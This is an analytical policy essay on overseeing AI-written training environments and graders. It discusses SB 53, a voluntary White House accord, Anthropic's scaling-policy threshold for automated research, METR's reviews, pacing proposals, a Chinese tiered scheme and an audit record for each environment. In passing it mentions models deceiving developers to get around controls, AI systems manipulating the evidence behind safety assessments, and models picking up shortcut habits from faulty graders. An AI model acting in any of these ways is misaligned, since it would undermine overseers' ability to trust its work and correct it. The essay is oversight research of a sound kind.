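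California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers' internal use of AI models, which product laws usually miss. Large developers of frontier models must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including risk from internal use. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of that risk, normally every three months. A model that writes graders for its successor is in internal use, perhaps months before any public release, so the law covers this work. But it addresses only catastrophic risk, and the hospital's booking error would fall far below the threshold, which is roughly a single incident that contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage.

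SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents. Most of the listed incidents involve actual injury or catastrophe, but one covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Finding a thousand faulty graders would not by itself be a reportable incident, even though it might be the best available warning.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is newer and weaker. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general, adopted by an executive order that the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes. Six companies signed the accord in September 2026. It is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The deadlines followed in December, according to Stan (2026),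 in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December each company is to form a team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

None of these dated commitments mentions training environments or data, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Basu (2026) gives a harsher summary in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, writing that the companies are to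 press ahead, project optimism and police themselves. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was also considering whether to make the accord binding.

The January standards are the best opportunity for oversight of curricula, because the companies still have to decide what counts as a technical safety control. If they include the vetting of environments, the auditors can check a sample of graders. Otherwise, a company could pass its audit with graders that no person has ever read.

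### A threshold based on speed

A company's own rules relate more directly to the training material than any of these laws. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework that links certain levels of AI capability to safety measures. A model meets the policy's threshold for automated research if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times their cost. It also meets the threshold if AI progress becomes twice as fast as the company would otherwise expect and twice as fast as its best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and automation is a plausible cause of much of the doubling.

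Doubling here means making two years' progress in one. Anthropic gives the example of a normal year in which computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each improve threefold, for a ninefold gain overall. A year at double speed would bring an 81-fold gain. Doubling progress in this sense is much harder than doubling what each researcher gets done.

One measure tied to this threshold bears directly on curricula. Anthropic plans to log all critical AI-development activities and have AI search the logs for problems, including training processes or data that conflict with its public constitution, which describes how it wants Claude to behave. The search could cover every grader, but AI would be doing it. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company's commitment at this threshold is to pursue the relevant goals in its safety roadmap. Anthropic describes those goals as public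 targets, not hard commitments.

Someone also has to decide when a company has crossed a threshold. Anthropic makes that judgment in periodic risk reports, and METR has reviewed the parts about automated research. In its first review, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR did not think that the February 2026 report adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research considerably but "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version was less certain. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but Anthropic also considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

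In a conclusion published in November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic wrote in the filing for its share offering, which Cotra quotes, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra interprets METR's figures to mean that the company had already met it.

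A threshold like this one makes a dispute over whether 1.97 counts as two almost inevitable. The confidence interval of METR's later estimate extended well below and above two, so the data could not show whether the company had crossed the threshold. Speed also takes time to measure. After three months, a company that has doubled its rate of progress is only three months ahead of the old trend, and one unusually good model could produce the same lead. It would be safer for the measures to apply once a company can no longer rule out having crossed the threshold.

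The outside review was useful here, because a reader of the public report alone would have thought the company was further below the threshold than its private estimates suggested. Voluntary reporting has also been more informative than sceptics expected. Mowshowitz, who had doubted the value of these reports, concedes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company disclosed a good deal it did not have to, some of it alarming.

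For curricula, though, speed is the wrong thing to measure. A company could stay well below the threshold while models wrote all of its graders, or cross it while people still approved every one. A second threshold could use something a developer can count exactly, such as the share of training tasks whose grader no person has read. Crossing it would not be evidence of catastrophic risk, but it would show when the company's approval no longer meant that a person had read the grader.

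### Delegating, waiting and pacing

Anthropic argues for delegating more work to AI systems, including much of the checking, partly because there is more of it than people could ever do by themselves. Anthropic reports that in April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. People would also struggle to check every grader themselves. In the hospital case, an AI reviewer might well have found the missing dates, which a person tired from reviewing hundreds of sets of tests could easily have missed.

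An AI reviewer may share the blind spots of the AI that designed the curriculum, and if an AI gives the approval, nobody is answerable for the result. Anthropic warns in its scaling policy that once AI systems do much of the analysis behind a safety assessment, people have to consider that the systems may have manipulated key evidence. A developer could keep most of the benefit of AI review by letting AI review everything and making one named person answerable for the reviewer's error rate. That person would have to read only enough graders to know how often the reviewer is wrong.

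In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on companies to improve AI capabilities more slowly so that safety work could keep up (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). Two months later, he outlined a law that would limit the speed of full recursive self-improvement (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). Under this law, a developer that had trained a much stronger model would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting it help build the next one.

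The wait is well timed for AI-designed training because it falls after a model exists but before it can write graders for its successor. It is also easy to verify, because a date is harder to dispute than a rate of progress. Reading 10,000 environments in that time would take about 39 to 58 full-time reviewers, at two hours per environment. It would be better to have the new model write a few hundred trial environments during the wait and have people examine them in detail. At the same rate, ten reviewers could examine 300 in a week and a half.

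The effect of the wait depends largely on what counts as "much stronger". A developer that improves its model in small steps might never have to wait, even though small steps can add up to a large change, as in the simple model of drift. The wait also does not address the model that is already writing graders. And unless there is a test that the new model can fail, the developer may spend the 90 days preparing the next training run.

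Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the industry regulate itself and points out that Amodei's company, Anthropic, is currently winning the race. This is a good reason not to let Anthropic set the terms, but it isn't an argument against a waiting period that a government enforces. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Amodei opposes a full pause because he thinks authoritarian states would build powerful AI first and the world would lose great benefits.

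In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asks the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The case for acting together is strong because, as Anthropic also argues, if one developer stops while others carry on, those with the weakest protections set the pace.

A tool for pacing has to measure something that rival companies and governments will accept, and AI's share of curriculum design would be a difficult measure to agree on. Two honest inspectors of DeepSeek's 2025 agent tasks could put that share at 64% if they counted instructions or 5% if they counted whole environments. Inspectors would also need to see training material that companies currently hide from one another. The letter is best read as a request to start working on these problems, since the tools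 would come too late for the models now in training.

### Splitting the loop

A proposal from China would restrict how the work is organised. Huxiu's *当AI开始自己造自己* ("When AI starts to build itself", 2026) sets out five tiers with increasingly strict rules. The last column below, which is not part of the proposal, illustrates where the kinds of training discussed so far might fall.

| Tier | Rule | Possible example |
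|---|---|---|
| 1. Ordinary help with research | No extra limits | A model drafts one bug report, and a programmer approves it |
| 2. Automatic improvement towards a fixed goal | Isolation and logs | A model sets the 24 numbers for its next puzzles |
| 3. AI proposes ideas and changes the system's structure | Limited resources, compulsory outside testing | An agent decides which skills are missing and writes environments for them |
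| 4. AI does most of the research and development | Special licence, continuous audit | Agents design, build, inspect and repair most of a curriculum |
| 5. The full loop | No unsupervised development; international assessment of every experiment | AI also chooses the goals and trains the successor |

Four "gates" go with the tiers. The first limits what a system may change by itself, the second limits its access to important resources, and the third requires human approval for every major change before deployment. The fourth, which matters most for graders, splits up the steps of the loop so that no single system carries out all of them. The system that designed a task would therefore not decide whether the task was good. Huxiu also calls for logs that nobody can alter, clearly assigned personal responsibility, and liability insurance that matches the tier.

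This approach is attractive because regulators wouldn't have to guess which capability is dangerous. Huxiu criticises OpenAI's and Anthropic's plans for starting from capabilities and catastrophic risk and paying too little attention to the loop. Separation would have helped in the hospital case, where nobody outside the chain of models looked at the tests.

But the categories would be hard to enforce. DeepSeek already uses one agent to build environments and another to inspect them, but if both run on the same model, they are not really separate. A useful rule would have to require models with different origins. One project can also belong to several tiers at once, and its developer would have an incentive to describe it by the lowest. The ban on the top tier is easier to defend. According to Huxiu, no publicly known system had closed the full loop by July 2026, so companies would not have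 to stop anything they were already doing. A ban will be harder to introduce once companies depend on such a system.

### Institutions, and doubts about the idea itself

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), want more of the effort to happen outside the laboratory. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take automated AI research seriously, but they think the speed of AI's effects will depend largely on changes in people and organisations. They therefore argue for reforming institutions and call society's resilience the most neglected defence.

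A hospital can test its own software on leap days without knowing who wrote the developer's graders. Its insurer could require such tests, and a public investigator could have the power to demand the developer's records. These protections would limit the damage from a model's bad habits, whatever their source, and people can support them without agreeing on how near superintelligence is. But they wouldn't stop a developer from passing a habit on to the next model. Institutions usually take years to change, and by the time the hospital notices an error, the model may already have written training tasks for a successor.

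In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the artist and researcher Eryk Salvaggio (2026) doubts that the loop will work as advertised and asks what the "self" in self-improvement is. Models have improved most on tasks whose answers a program can check, but that doesn't mean they are improving at everything else that building a successor requires. Salvaggio compares a closed loop to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker, because without new information the system amplifies what is already there.

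An experiment Salvaggio cites supports this. Researchers gave models the questions behind unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a large AI conference, and had the papers' human authors grade the results. The models could handle the technical setup for an experiment, but they failed to use feedback or to start again when an approach was clearly not working. This is good evidence against letting them choose the goals.

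It is weaker evidence against AI-written curricula, because those loops aren't closed. DeepSeek's curriculum, for example, draws on real software projects and on complaints from its models' users. The hospital error needs only one model to write a poor grader for another, not an intelligence explosion. In Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026), the computer scientist John Thickstun points out that models have helped to create their successors for years.

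Fortune reports that some companies call any feedback from AI on a model's development recursive self-improvement, while others reserve the term for a fully autonomous process. This matters to someone drafting a law, because a ban on "recursive self-improvement" could cover nearly all current AI development or none of it, depending on the definition. Salvaggio quotes a more practical idea from a technical paper, that "every improvement loop is a claim that some signal can substitute for human judgment". A regulator can ask a developer which signal that is. For the date library, it would be tests on three dates, which substitute for a programmer reading the repair.

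### A record for one environment

To answer that question years later, a developer needs to have written it down at the time. A usable record for the date task might look like this, with invented entries:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identity | Digital fingerprint of the exact files; generator 41, batch 7 |
| Author | Name and exact version of the model, with the instructions it received |
| Specification | "500 well-tested projects, each with one broken function", and the name of the person who wrote this |
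| Grader | Complete code of the tests, with every later change |
| Checks passed | The original code passes and the broken code fails; a second model, with its version, found no loophole |
| Approver | A named engineer, who read the specification and 5 of the 500 tasks, but not this one |
| Models trained on it | First and last checkpoint, number of attempts, share with full reward |

With this record, the hospital's investigator could rerun the tests on wrong answers and confirm the fault. They could also look up the other 499 tasks in the batch, find every model that had trained on them and ask the engineer why five seemed enough. If the second model turns out to have a blind spot, the developer can list everything that only that model had checked. The dates in the record also show what the developer knew when it approved the batch, which is what Thompson's standard requires. If engineers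 had already reported the same gap in an earlier batch, the developer could not use ignorance as an excuse.

The record would not prove that this task caused the habit, because thousands of other tasks could have taught the same shortcut. The best test would be to retrain from the checkpoint before the batch, leaving that batch out, and compare the results. This would have to be repeated several times because chance alone makes runs differ. It would take a lot of computing and a second record of the mix and order of the whole curriculum. If the habit came from several batches together, removing any one might change nothing.

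Some entries could also be wrong, because a contractor who secretly used a model would be listed as the author. If the developer published the fingerprints at the time of training, outsiders could later detect any change to the files without having seen their contents, but they couldn't detect an entry that was false from the start. A preference hidden in the author's choice of numbers would not show up in any field.

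Software can fill in most of the record automatically. The approver's entry is the only one that takes much human effort, so it is the one people will be most tempted to treat as a formality. If every environment requires a signature, busy engineers will sign for environments they haven't opened. The form should therefore allow the entry "nobody read this", which is more useful to an investigator than a false signature. A developer can also count these entries to find out how much of its training no person has examined.
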